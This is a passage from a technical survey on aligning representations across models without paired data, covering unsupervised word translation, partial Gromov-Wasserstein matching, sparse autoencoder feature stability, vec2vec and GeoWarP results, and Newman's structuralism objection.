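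| Languages | Correct without pairs | Correct starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

For the last three rows, the right-hand column shows that a map good enough for 28–43% of the words existed, but the unpaired search failed to find it. These failures are therefore not evidence of missing structure. In about one run in ten, a different random start brought Estonian, Finnish or Greek up to roughly the Turkish level. The search also failed completely for English and Spanish when the two sets of vectors came from different training algorithms, and almost completely when they came from different kinds of text.

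An experiment by Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, supports the distinction between a failed search and a missing correspondence. They matched English to English, so a correct match was certain to exist, and made the two sets of vectors increasingly different. With vectors from two different algorithms, their method matched 59% of words correctly from a random start and 98.5% from a start computed from the solution to an easier version of the problem.

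Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, measured how common the failures were. They tested the most robust unpaired method then available on 210 combinations of 15 languages, with five restarts each. In 87 combinations (41%), every restart scored close to zero. When the same procedure began with 500 to 1,000 known word pairs, it never failed and beat the unpaired version on all 210 combinations. The later steps were identical, so the failures came from the initial guess.

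Even with known pairs, some languages aligned much worse than others. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) found that too little training explained much of this gap, which researchers had mostly blamed on differences between the languages themselves, such as rich systems of word endings. Two sets of English vectors matched perfectly for common words only when the smaller training text had at least a million sentences, and for rarer words only when it had at least five million. Spanish vectors trained on only as much text as the Quechua Wikipedia contains were as hard to align with English as Quechua vectors were.

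They also compared Spanish with Basque, scoring each alignment with English from 0 to 1 by how high the right translation ranked. The gap between the two languages was 0.291 with all available text. It fell to 0.251 with equal amounts of text, 0.243 when the topics also matched, and 0.129 after they reduced every word to its dictionary form. The last drop supports their explanation less than its size suggests, because the gap narrowed mainly through a fall in the Spanish score, from 0.663 to 0.533, while the Basque score also fell slightly. More text does not guarantee a successful search. Søgaard and his colleagues had already tried the unpaired method on a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words, and it still translated nothing correctly.

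Later work on word translation increasingly tried to make the two spaces more alike instead of relying on their existing similarity. It did this by training the word vectors, in some cases with an existing dictionary as a guide. *GRI* (2023), which belongs to this line of work, still calls the assumption of approximate isomorphism a core limitation of mapping methods. Such training can produce better dictionaries, but it no longer tests whether independently trained representations can be matched without pairs. Work on newer unpaired aligners has returned to that question, using the representations of much larger models.

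## Partial matches and concepts with no counterpart

The matchings in the previous sections gave every concept exactly one partner. But two models that learned from different data may not have the same concepts, and a method that has to pair every concept will then produce false pairs and may also break up correct ones.

### Missing, split and crossing concepts

A one-to-one correspondence can fail because a concept is missing from one model. A model trained only on photographs of farms, for example, has nothing that corresponds to a jellyfish. The correspondence can also fail because one concept splits into several. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (goluboy) and dark blue (siniy) instead of a single word for blue.

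The hardest case is when boundaries cross. English distinguishes a river from a stream mainly by size. French distinguishes a fleuve, which reaches the sea, from a rivière, which joins another river. Real usage is less tidy, but in outline the words divide waterways like this:

| | Reaches the sea | Joins another river |
|---|---|---|
| Large | river, fleuve | river, rivière |
| Small | stream, fleuve | stream, rivière |

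A partial matching pairs some concepts one to one and leaves the rest unpaired, so it allows for concepts with no counterpart. A many-to-one matching lets several concepts share a partner, so both Russian blues can map to English "blue". The reverse translation is not unique, because a translator given only "blue" can't tell which Russian word to use.

Neither kind of matching works for the river words, because "river" covers some but not all fleuves and some but not all rivières. An exact translation has to use the cells of the table, such as "large waterway that reaches the sea". Individual waterways can still be matched, since the Thames is the same item in both languages. Two models can therefore match on every item and still group the items differently.

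### How a forced match displaces correct ones

Suppose two models each place five temperature words on a line. Model X has no word for scorching and model Y has no word for freezing.

| Word | Position in X | Position in Y |
|---|---|---|
| freezing | 0 | |
| cold | 10 | 10 |
| cool | 21 | 21 |
| warm | 33 | 33 |
| hot | 46 | 46 |
| scorching | | 60 |

The four shared words have exactly the same distances in both models, but a full matching must also pair "freezing" with a word. If the four correct pairs are kept, the only word left is "scorching", at the other end of the scale, and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost is 239. Moving every word up one place (freezing to cold, cold to cool, cool to warm, warm to hot, and hot to scorching) has a cost of 4, the lowest of all 120 matchings. Because of one unshared word in each model, the lowest-cost matching gets all four shared words wrong, and an agent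 using it would make a room hot when told to keep it warm.

A method that has to find only four pairs chooses the correct ones, which have a mismatch of 0. The next best choice reverses the shared words, pairing cold with hot and cool with warm, and has a mismatch of 2.

Partial Gromov-Wasserstein matching works this way. The general version of the method gives each possible pair of items i and k a weight T(i, k), and minimises

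Σ ( d_X(i, j) − d_Y(k, l) )² T(i, k) T(j, l).

Normally the weights for each item must add up to that item's frequency. The partial version lets them add up to less and fixes only the total, which would be four fifths here. Leftover items don't count toward the mismatch being minimized. Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein matching lets the total vary and adds a penalty when an item's matched weight departs from its frequency, so it tends to leave an item out when matching it would add more mismatch than the penalty.

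Someone still has to choose the total or the penalty. Picking whichever value gives the lowest mismatch doesn't work, because any single pair has a mismatch of 0. In the temperature example, the lowest mismatch stays at 0 up to four pairs and then jumps to 4, a clear sign to stop at four. In real models the distances contain errors, so each extra pair adds some mismatch and the jump may be hard to see. A penalty that is too high brings back the shifted scale, and one that is too low discards good pairs.

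An unmatched concept may also have a counterpart that the other model represents in a different position. A missing concept can make the matching of the remaining ones ambiguous. If one model lacks the fifth concept in the rectangle example, the four corners again have four equally good matchings.

### Identical geometry, different directions

In these examples, a concept is a point. Researchers who study the inside of a network often treat a concept as a direction instead, which they call a feature. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more the concept applies.

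Two models can have identical geometry but different features, and CKA cannot detect the difference because it ignores rotation. Suppose the first axis of model X encodes a waterway's size and the second encodes its distance from the sea, and model Y contains the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees. CKA is 1, and the distances between vectors are the same in both models. But X's size direction is halfway between Y's two axes, with a cosine of 0.71 to each (1 would mean the same direction). The mismatch grows with the number of dimensions. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the Y axis closest to a given X axis typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it.

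The size direction still exists in Y, and anyone who knows the rotation can find it, but none of Y's own axes corresponds to it. Whether that matters depends partly on whether networks have preferred axes. One reason to think they do is that many layers apply a nonlinear function to each entry of the vector separately, and a rotation would change the result.

### Matching individual neurons

Each entry of a layer's vector is the output of one neuron, so the simplest test is to look for matching neurons in different networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and compared how their neurons responded to the same images. In the first layer, 17% of one copy's neurons had no correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in another copy, compared with 92% in the fourth layer.

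The researchers also compared one-to-one matching with a version in which several neurons could share a partner. Most of the well-matched neurons kept the same partner either way, but some of the others had much weaker matches when partners couldn't be shared. Li and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the temperature example. If one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to be matched with an almost unrelated neuron. They found that a weighted sum of a few neurons in one network could often predict a neuron in the other, with an average of 2.5 neurons being enough in the second layer. Much of the information was therefore present in both networks but divided differently among their neurons.

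Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) used a partial matching in *Rosetta Neurons*, keeping a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches. They typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as the colour red or the outline of an object, across image classifiers and image generators.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted such neurons in much larger models, including language models with up to 30 billion parameters. This time, two neurons matched only if each was the other's best match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced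 few matches and no such trend, so the matching rule alone probably didn't create the pattern.

The shared neurons also became more specific as models grew. One of them almost perfectly distinguished JavaScript from other languages in a collection of code. Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to competition for neurons. A network has more features than neurons, so only the most useful features have their own neuron, and the rest share neurons in mixtures that differ between networks. If that is right, the concepts that matter most for predicting the data should be the easiest to match, but they need not be the ones that matter most to a goal.

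### Sparse autoencoders with different random starts

If most neurons contain mixtures, individual neurons are the wrong units to match. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixing. It learns a large dictionary of features, usually many more than the vector has entries, and rebuilds each vector h of the network from a few of them:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + …,

where e₁ is the direction of the first feature, z₁ is how strongly it is active, and most of the z's are zero.

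*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of one small language model, with the same text in the same order but different random initializations. This is a cleaner test than comparing two networks because both autoencoders describe the same vectors, so the geometry is identical by construction.

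They paired the 32,768 features of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds the vector. Only 42% of features were shared. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

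Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It was forced into a pair with a feature that responded to characters inside longer words, and their alignment was only 0.10. Some features also split, which means that a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with several specific ones. In a related problem called absorption, a feature for the word "lion" can stop the feature for "starts with L" from activating when it should. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between runs.

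Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that consistent features are achievable. On another layer of the same small model, they reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine is not comparable with the share of features whose cosine is above 0.7, and because Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and selected the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Their average cosine was also much higher for the most frequently active features (0.96) than for the rarest (0.51).

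Song and colleagues also appeal to a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every vector is a combination of at most k features from a dictionary of d, the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors perfectly, and different combinations never give the same vector. Then some set of examples determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. The set in the theorem has k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. A smaller set may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, so it cannot explain how consistent real autoencoders are.

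Their experiments with synthetic data show how spare capacity causes runs to disagree. When an autoencoder had 160 features to represent 80 true ones, it recovered the true features well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. But agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because several learned features could represent the same true one, and the runs differed in which they used.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently each feature reappeared across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share to 8%, where it levelled off. The unstable features were rarer and responded mostly to fragments of words and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's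 predictions. Most of the stable features disappeared on an untrained GPT-2, so these seem to reflect something the network learned.

These studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Song and colleagues found the TopK type, which allows a fixed number of active features, more consistent than the older ReLU type. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, although in their tests the ReLU type also captured less of the variation in the vectors. Agreement therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the network, so low agreement is weak evidence that the network has no definite features.

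Some features may be unstable because the concept has no natural boundaries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models arrange many concepts along curves or surfaces, such as a circle for the days of the week or a curved sheet for colours. An autoencoder can cover a circle with features that each respond to one stretch of it. Another run can divide the same circle at different points, and the two sets of features then overlap only partly, as "river" and "fleuve" do. Both sets are valid and cover the whole circle.

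### Scoring concepts separately from vectors

A whole-space score such as CKA doesn't use autoencoder features, so it would be the same whether two models' autoencoders agreed on every feature or on none. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* therefore separates two properties of a pair of models, each with its own autoencoder. Translation holds if encoding the first model's vector for an image with the first autoencoder and decoding the result with the second gives the second model's vector for that image. Concept consistency holds if the same image activates the same numbered features in both autoencoders.

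The framework scores each property with practical tests, such as whether a classifier built from a few features in one model still works in the other. In a separate check, people recognised matched features better when these scores were high. The researchers then trained autoencoders on three image models, rewarding different properties.

| What the training rewarded | Translation | Concept consistency |
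|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding each model's own vectors only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Also translation, with paired images | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Also concept consistency, with paired images | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, with paired images | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, without pairs | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, with pairs for 1% of images | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Neither good translation nor good concept consistency guaranteed the other. When there are more features than dimensions, different sets of active features can decode to the same vector, so a correct vector does not determine which concepts are active.

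The failure without pairs does not rule out other methods that use no pairs, because the training only made the overall distributions of vectors and features agree. It did not compare distances within each model, as Gromov-Wasserstein matching does. The success with 1% of pairs is encouraging, but the training images came from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images, so 1% is still nearly 13,000 pairs.

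### Whether matching subspaces is enough

One reply is that a feature is only a choice of axis, so we should match the subspaces that groups of features span (planes and higher-dimensional spaces), regardless of which axes each model uses inside them.

Gerasimov and colleagues give the best support for this reply. In a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered roughly the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also spanned much the same subspace. But that subspace had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal.

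Other evidence is less favourable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. They looked for a group of neurons in each of two networks such that weighted sums of either group's responses could reproduce the other's within a set error. They found very little agreement in most convolutional layers, and almost none in deep networks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests a tool that learns small subspaces, called blocks, instead of single directions. Over ten runs on artificial data, a single block almost always captured a line segment, sphere, helix or torus. Other shapes came out differently from run to run, often because they split across several blocks, so larger units reduce splitting but don't eliminate it.

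The reply does succeed when we know an accurate map between the vectors themselves and the goal is a function of the vector. Suppose the goal in model X is to increase ⟨w, x⟩, the extent of x in some direction w, and model Y contains the same vectors rotated by R, so that y = Rx. Then

⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨Rw, y⟩,

and the agent can pursue the same goal in Y by using the direction Rw. It makes no difference whether Y has a feature there. A goal about the size of waterways survives the move to a model that sorts them by whether they reach the sea.

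Knowing only that two subspaces match is much less useful. Suppose a plane in each model represents temperature and humidity, which vary independently and by the same amount. We know that the planes match, but not the angle θ by which one is rotated relative to the other. A goal of raising the temperature is then translated into a goal whose correlation with temperature is cos θ. At 90 degrees the agent controls the humidity instead, and at 180 degrees it cools the room. The translation is safe only for goals that treat every direction in the plane alike, such as keeping conditions close to average.

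We also need the named concept to state a goal in words or check it. To tell an agent never to serve death caps, someone has to find where the model separates death caps from edible mushrooms and test whether it does so correctly. If the model never learned this distinction, its vectors don't contain it, and matching larger subspaces won't add it.

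## Experiments that match representations without pairs

Early unpaired word translation often failed because the search started in the wrong place, even when a good translation existed. Since 2025, researchers using larger models and better starting points have matched some text encoders (models that turn a passage into a vector) almost perfectly, but they have matched images with captions only roughly.

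Most of these studies report an error called FOSCTTM, short for "fraction of samples closer than the true match". To compute it, researchers translate each item's vector, find the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the result than the true match does, and average this share over all items. A perfect translation has an error of 0 and a random one has an error of 0.5. The calculation requires known pairs, but the researchers use them only to evaluate the translation.

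### Matching clusters, then fitting a rotation

GeoWarP, the method of Schnaus and colleagues, can start from a set of photographs and a set of captions that belong to none of them. It subtracts each set's average vector from the vectors in that set and scales every vector to length 1. It then sorts 10,000 photographs into 30 clusters of similar vectors, does the same with 10,000 captions, and keeps only the centre of each cluster.

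The next task is to match the 30 photograph centres to the 30 caption centres. Here is a smaller example with invented numbers.

| Similarity between cluster centres | Photographs | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| animals and food | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| animals and vehicles | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| food and vehicles | −0.20 | −0.15 |

One way to score a matching is to multiply each similarity among the photographs by the corresponding similarity among the captions and add the products. The correct matching scores 0.12, swapping food and vehicles scores 0.10, and the other four matchings score 0.03 or less. *mini-vec2vec*, which introduced this stage, uses this rule and conjectures that the similarities contain enough information to identify the matching uniquely. GeoWarP instead picks the matching with the highest CKA, which the studies of convergence calculated with the pairing already known.

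Thirty cluster centres have about 2.7 × 10³² possible matchings, but a good solver can handle a problem of this size. In a separate test, GeoWarP's solver found the provably best matching for up to 40 items. GeoWarP repeats the clustering and matching on 30 fresh samples and averages the results.

The matched centres serve as landmarks. GeoWarP assigns each photograph a caption of its own, favouring pairs that are close to the same landmarks. The true captions are missing, so every pair is wrong, but a photograph of a dog on a beach may well get a caption about another dog outdoors. GeoWarP next finds the rotation that brings the photographs' vectors closest to those of their assigned captions. If the rows of X and Y are the paired vectors, and XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition (a standard way to factor a matrix), the best rotation is UVᵀ. The method rotates the photographs'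 vectors, assigns captions again and refits the rotation, 100 times in all. Because thousands of pairs together determine one rotation, many of their errors cancel.

The starting point matters most. Schnaus and colleagues compared several ways to start on two text encoders, without the later refinement. Gromov-Wasserstein matching of 1,024 individual items gave an error of 0.46 or 0.53, depending on how it was initialised. Matching 30 cluster centres gave an error of 0.070 with the solver from mini-vec2vec and 0.000 with the better solver. The encoders were the same each time, so the two larger errors came from the search, not from a lack of shared structure.

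### Adversarial training

Jha and colleagues' vec2vec, the method behind their strong version of the Platonic hypothesis, trains one neural network, F, to translate from the first space to the second, and another, G, to translate back. Training penalises three main kinds of failure.

- A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones. F is penalised when the discriminator succeeds. This is the adversarial loss.
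- Translating a vector x there and back should return x, so the cycle loss is the average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖².
- Inner products should survive, so a third loss compares ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ with ⟨F(xᵢ), F(xⱼ)⟩.

None of these losses can distinguish between translations that differ by a symmetry of the data, so adversarial training shares this limit with Gromov-Wasserstein matching.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per encoder, drawn from Natural Questions, a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. The nearest of 8,192 candidates to a translated vector was the correct one for 82–100% of passages, depending on the encoders. However, three of the five encoders derive from the same earlier model, BERT, and in the 6 of 20 translation directions between them, 99–100% of vectors could already be matched without translation. In the other 14 directions, vec2vec still scored 82–100%,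 while untranslated vectors scored 0%, as did direct matching by optimal transport, even though every true partner was among the candidates.

Accuracy fell on text unlike the training data. In the same 14 directions, vec2vec found the right medical record only 1–60% of the time. With CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on captioned images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Someone with no pairs may be unable to tell which run is best. When Schnaus and colleagues repeated the experiment and averaged over all runs, vec2vec did only slightly better than chance.

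| Method | Average error, ten encoder pairs | Error on the worst encoder pair |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.4094 | 0.5288 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.0003 | 0.0024 |
| GeoWarP | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

With GeoWarP, the true partner's average rank among 8,192 candidates was between 1.0 and 1.3 for nine of the ten pairs of encoders, and 2.2 for the tenth. Three of the ten pairs are easy ones that share BERT, but results for the other seven were about as good. The two sets of passages did not overlap, so the method was not exploiting accidental irregularities in a shared set. This is good evidence for the strong hypothesis as Jha and colleagues stated it, for models of the same kind. It also suggests that these text encoders differ by little more than a rotation, since translating between them did not require a flexible neural network.

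### Images and captions

Matching across modalities began with whole classes. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers averaged the vectors of all images in each class and matched these averages to the class names by their distances alone. The method requires knowing which images belong to the same class, and it matches at most a few dozen classes, not individual images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 37.3% of images correctly with one pair of models. GeoWarP reached 69.1% with the same pair, although it had learned its rotation from other photographs.

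The main test of GeoWarP covered all 21 combinations of seven image representations and three text representations. The method received the images from one half of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several captions each, and the captions from the other half. GeoWarP's average error was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was mostly near chance. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched images and texts, has an error of 0.0006.

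The test set had 40,504 photographs, so an error of 0.154 means that, on average, about 6,200 wrong captions were closer than the right one. For CLIP, the average is about 24.

GeoWarP got many broad categories right. It placed an average of 47% of CIFAR-10 images nearest to the right class name across the 21 combinations, compared with 10% for guessing. On a harder test with 100 classes from ImageNet, the right class was among the nearest five for 26.5% of images, compared with 5% for guessing.

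Schnaus and colleagues also connected the translation to an image generator that had never been trained on text. Given only a translated caption, the generator usually produced the right kind of object and scene but often missed details. They used another model to answer questions about each picture based on its caption. It answered 55% correctly, compared with 84% for real photographs and 27% for pictures generated through an arbitrary map.

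The method also worked with photographs from MS COCO and captions from a different collection. The average error rose to 0.236, mainly because one of the three text representations works badly with long captions.

The coarse results are consistent with the geometry. When Schnaus and colleagues grouped the items into clusters, the arrangement of the cluster centres was much more similar across the two modalities than the arrangement of items within a cluster. Ten directions preserved most of the similarity measured by CKA, but preserving most of the neighbour overlap took about a hundred.

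### Adding a few known pairs

GeoWarP can easily use known pairs. It treats them as extra landmarks whose partners are already fixed. It also includes them when fitting the rotation, giving them the same total weight as all the guessed pairs.

Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven methods designed to use pairs, on one combination of an image model and a language model. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competitor's. The advantage shrank to about 5 times with 50 pairs and 3 times with 100, and at 1,000 pairs a simple rotation fitted to the pairs nearly matched it. Most competitors needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's performance with none.

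The combination in this test is one of the easiest to align, with an error of about 0.02 before any pairs are added. The advantage may be smaller where the unpaired search starts out badly wrong.

### Pooling several encoders

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Pairwise to Collective* that the shared geometry of images and text allows an average error below 0.154. They used the same 21 combinations and the same frozen representations.

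They ran every image model on the same photographs and every text model on the same captions. This gives known pairs within each modality but none between them. They then joined each photograph's vectors from all the image models into one long vector, reduced it to 768 numbers, and did the same for the captions. GeoWarP's procedure found a single rotation C between the two pooled spaces. To translate from image model v to text model l, they use

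W = Q_v C R_lᵀ,

where Q_v takes model v's vectors into the pooled image space and R_l takes model l's vectors into the pooled text space. Fitting Q_v and R_l is easy because the pairs within a modality are known.

Yin and colleagues counted a fit as failed if its error was above 0.05. They tried each combination with five random splits of the data, for a total of 105 fits.

| Method | Failed fits | Average error |
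|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each combination | 68 of 105 | 0.1457 |
| Pooled encoders | 0 of 105 | 0.0099 |
| Rotation fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0 of 105 | 0.0036 |

When iBOT-B, the image model that was hardest to match, was fitted to one text model without the other models, the average error was 0.447, which is close to chance. Pooling reduced the error to 0.020. Fitting only the two models but with 1,000 known photograph-caption pairs gave 0.023, so information about how other models arranged the same photographs and captions helped about as much here as the known pairs did.

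Pooling probably helps because the models' individual peculiarities partly cancel. Similarly, the theory of noisy copies predicts that a third copy of the same points allows matching to succeed with more noise. The pooled image and text spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single models. But including two versions of an image model whose geometry was unlike the others' made some fits collapse, until Yin and colleagues gave less weight to models that differed from the rest.

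Pooling also needs enough data. It failed on two smaller collections of about 8,000 and 15,000 images, with errors of 0.36 and 0.31. When the researchers kept the rotation found on MS COCO and used the smaller collections only to refit Q_v and R_l, the errors were about 0.015. A good translation therefore existed for both collections, but the search on them did not find it.

Yin and colleagues fitted their pooling method without image-text pairs, but they used the paired MS COCO test set to develop the method as well as to evaluate it. Someone with no pairs could not have compared design choices in the same way.

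### Close to the true partner, or exactly on it

With 40,504 candidates, an error of 0.0099 means that about 400 wrong captions were closer than the right one on average. Exact retrieval is a stricter test, in which a translation counts as right only if a true partner ranks first. Yin and colleagues measured it on Flickr30k, using 1,000 photographs with five captions each, and averaged the results over 12 combinations of models. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

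| Method | A true caption ranked first | The true photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Pooled encoders | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Rotation fitted to true pairs | 36.0% | 29.2% |

Even with pooled encoders, the top-ranked caption was wrong for about four out of five photographs. A rotation fitted to more than 41,000 true pairs also ranked a wrong caption first for almost two thirds of them. Most of the errors therefore come from the representations themselves, or from allowing only a rotation between them, rather than from the lack of pairs.

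Matching is again much easier for text. Yin and colleagues applied pooling to five English and five Chinese sentence encoders, using different sentences from TED talks in the two languages. The average error was 0.0018. In one of the five runs, the exact Chinese translation ranked first for 89.5% of English sentences, compared with 92.9% for rotations fitted to true pairs. Pooling mattered even between languages, since fitting each pair of encoders separately gave an average error of 0.277 in the same run.

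### When the best score goes to a wrong match

GeoWarP's refinement searches for the rotation and assignment that maximize the average inner product between assigned vectors. A fit can fail because the search missed the rotation that maximizes this average, or because a wrong rotation gives a higher average than a correct one.

Yin and colleagues tested this by taking the translations obtained by pooling and scoring them on the two original models. They examined 65 failed fits.

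| Error of the separate fit | Number of fits | The better translation also scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 48 | 44 |
| Above 0.3 | 17 | 2 |

In the 44 fits, the objective favoured the better translation, but the search had not reached it. In 15 of the 17 worst fits, the objective favoured the wrong translation, so a perfect search would not have returned the better one. This is the same problem as in the earlier example, where the geometry pairs wolves with cats, but here it occurs in real models.

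Pooling does not always fix this problem. Pooled fits had errors of 0.51 on radiology images with captions and 0.52 on molecules with descriptions, no better than chance. Rotations fitted to true pairs had errors of 0.15 and 0.06, so useful translations existed, but wrong translations again scored better on the objective.

A high score is therefore a poor guide to whether a match is right. Running four shorter searches for each combination and keeping the highest-scoring one reduced the failures only from 68 to 65.

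Yin and colleagues instead propose checking a translation against translations between entirely different image and text models, by measuring how often they assign a photograph the same caption. Given one successful and one failed translation picked at random, this agreement identifies the successful one 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the objective. But the amount of agreement that indicates success varies between collections. A threshold chosen on MS COCO rejected 13 of 20 successful translations on another set of images. The check would also miss a mistake that all the models share.

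### Similarity as a predictor of success

Schnaus and colleagues asked whether CKA, measured on known pairs, predicts how well GeoWarP matches representations without them. They compared 14 kinds of paired data from language, neuroscience, biology, medicine, chemistry, materials science and astronomy. CKA explained 69% of the variance in GeoWarP's error. Across combinations of image and text models, CKA explained 73% and neighbour overlap explained 40%. Here are six of the 14 kinds.

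| What the method matched | CKA | Neighbour overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in two text encoders | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Brain responses of two people | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins in cells | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

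This is the best evidence that similarity affects translation in practice. All six kinds of data with a CKA of 0.25 or less gave results close to chance, and no method is likely to do well when the two geometries have almost nothing in common. CKA also predicts success better than neighbour overlap does, even though overlap was the score whose upward trend remained after calibration. CKA may do better because GeoWarP starts from coarse clusters and CKA mostly measures coarse structure.

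The prediction is much less reliable for a single case. The brain responses and the tissue images have the same CKA, but GeoWarP's error was more than ten times larger for the tissue images. Gene activity and surface proteins have the highest CKA of all 14, but their error varied widely from run to run. In another set of cells, with a CKA of 0.86, a typical run separated the four cell types but swapped two of them, as we would expect from a near-symmetry between groups.

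The brain result comes from scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes. A separate encoder for each person turned every response into 128 numbers, and GeoWarP aligned each person's responses with everyone else's. The error between any two people ranged from 0.005 to 0.068. On average, the true partner ranked about 31st among roughly 900 candidates. A method designed for these data did about equally well, with an average error of 0.035. Unlike the colour recordings, these experiments needed no known pairs, but they aligned the responses only approximately.

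Schnaus and colleagues also acknowledge that CKA is limited because it has to be computed on known pairs. Researchers can use it to explain afterwards why a translation worked, but not to judge whether to trust a translation between two unpaired models.

### A perfect translation that the method misses

The same study includes a case in which the correct translation is known. Two people read the same sentences aloud, and a single speech model encoded both recordings. The two sets of vectors therefore share the same coordinates, so the identity map, which leaves every vector unchanged, is a perfect translation, with an error of 0.000.

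GeoWarP treats the two sets as if they came from unrelated models. It returned a rotation with an error of 0.265, meaning that on average 26.5% of the wrong candidates were closer than the true partner. Low similarity does not explain this error, because the two sets had a CKA of 0.855 and a neighbour overlap of 0.474, both higher than the averages for the text encoders that GeoWarP matched almost perfectly. Either the search got stuck, or a wrong rotation scored higher than the identity.

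Schnaus and colleagues tested four other kinds of data where one model can encode both sides, such as ordinary and thermal photographs. Subtracting each side's average and rescaling the vectors, with no search, beat GeoWarP on three and roughly matched it on the fourth. They therefore recommend GeoWarP only where no single model can encode both sides. In those cases, there is no identity map to compare with, so a failure like the one with the two voices would be harder to notice.

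## Philosophical arguments that structure does not fix meaning

Researchers who match photographs with captions can check the result because they know which caption belongs to which photograph. Max Newman, W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam each gave an argument about whether structure alone could determine what our words are about. The three arguments look alike, but they leave different things open to reinterpretation, so they differ in how much they prove.

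### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. For example, when we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect, but not what that respect is.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied with an argument that has two premises.

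1. On Russell's view, all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation R gives it a certain structure W. We know nothing else about R.
2. By Russell's own definition, any set of pairs of things counts as a relation. So any collection with the right number of members has some relation with structure W.

It follows that Russell's view allows us to know only how many things there are.

Newman's example of a structure is four people in a ring, where each knows their two neighbours but not the person opposite. Four people form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, and three of them are rings. Learning that acquaintance forms a ring among these four people rules out the other 61 patterns, but if we learn only that some relation forms a ring among them, we rule out nothing, because we can always pick four suitable pairs and call that set a relation.

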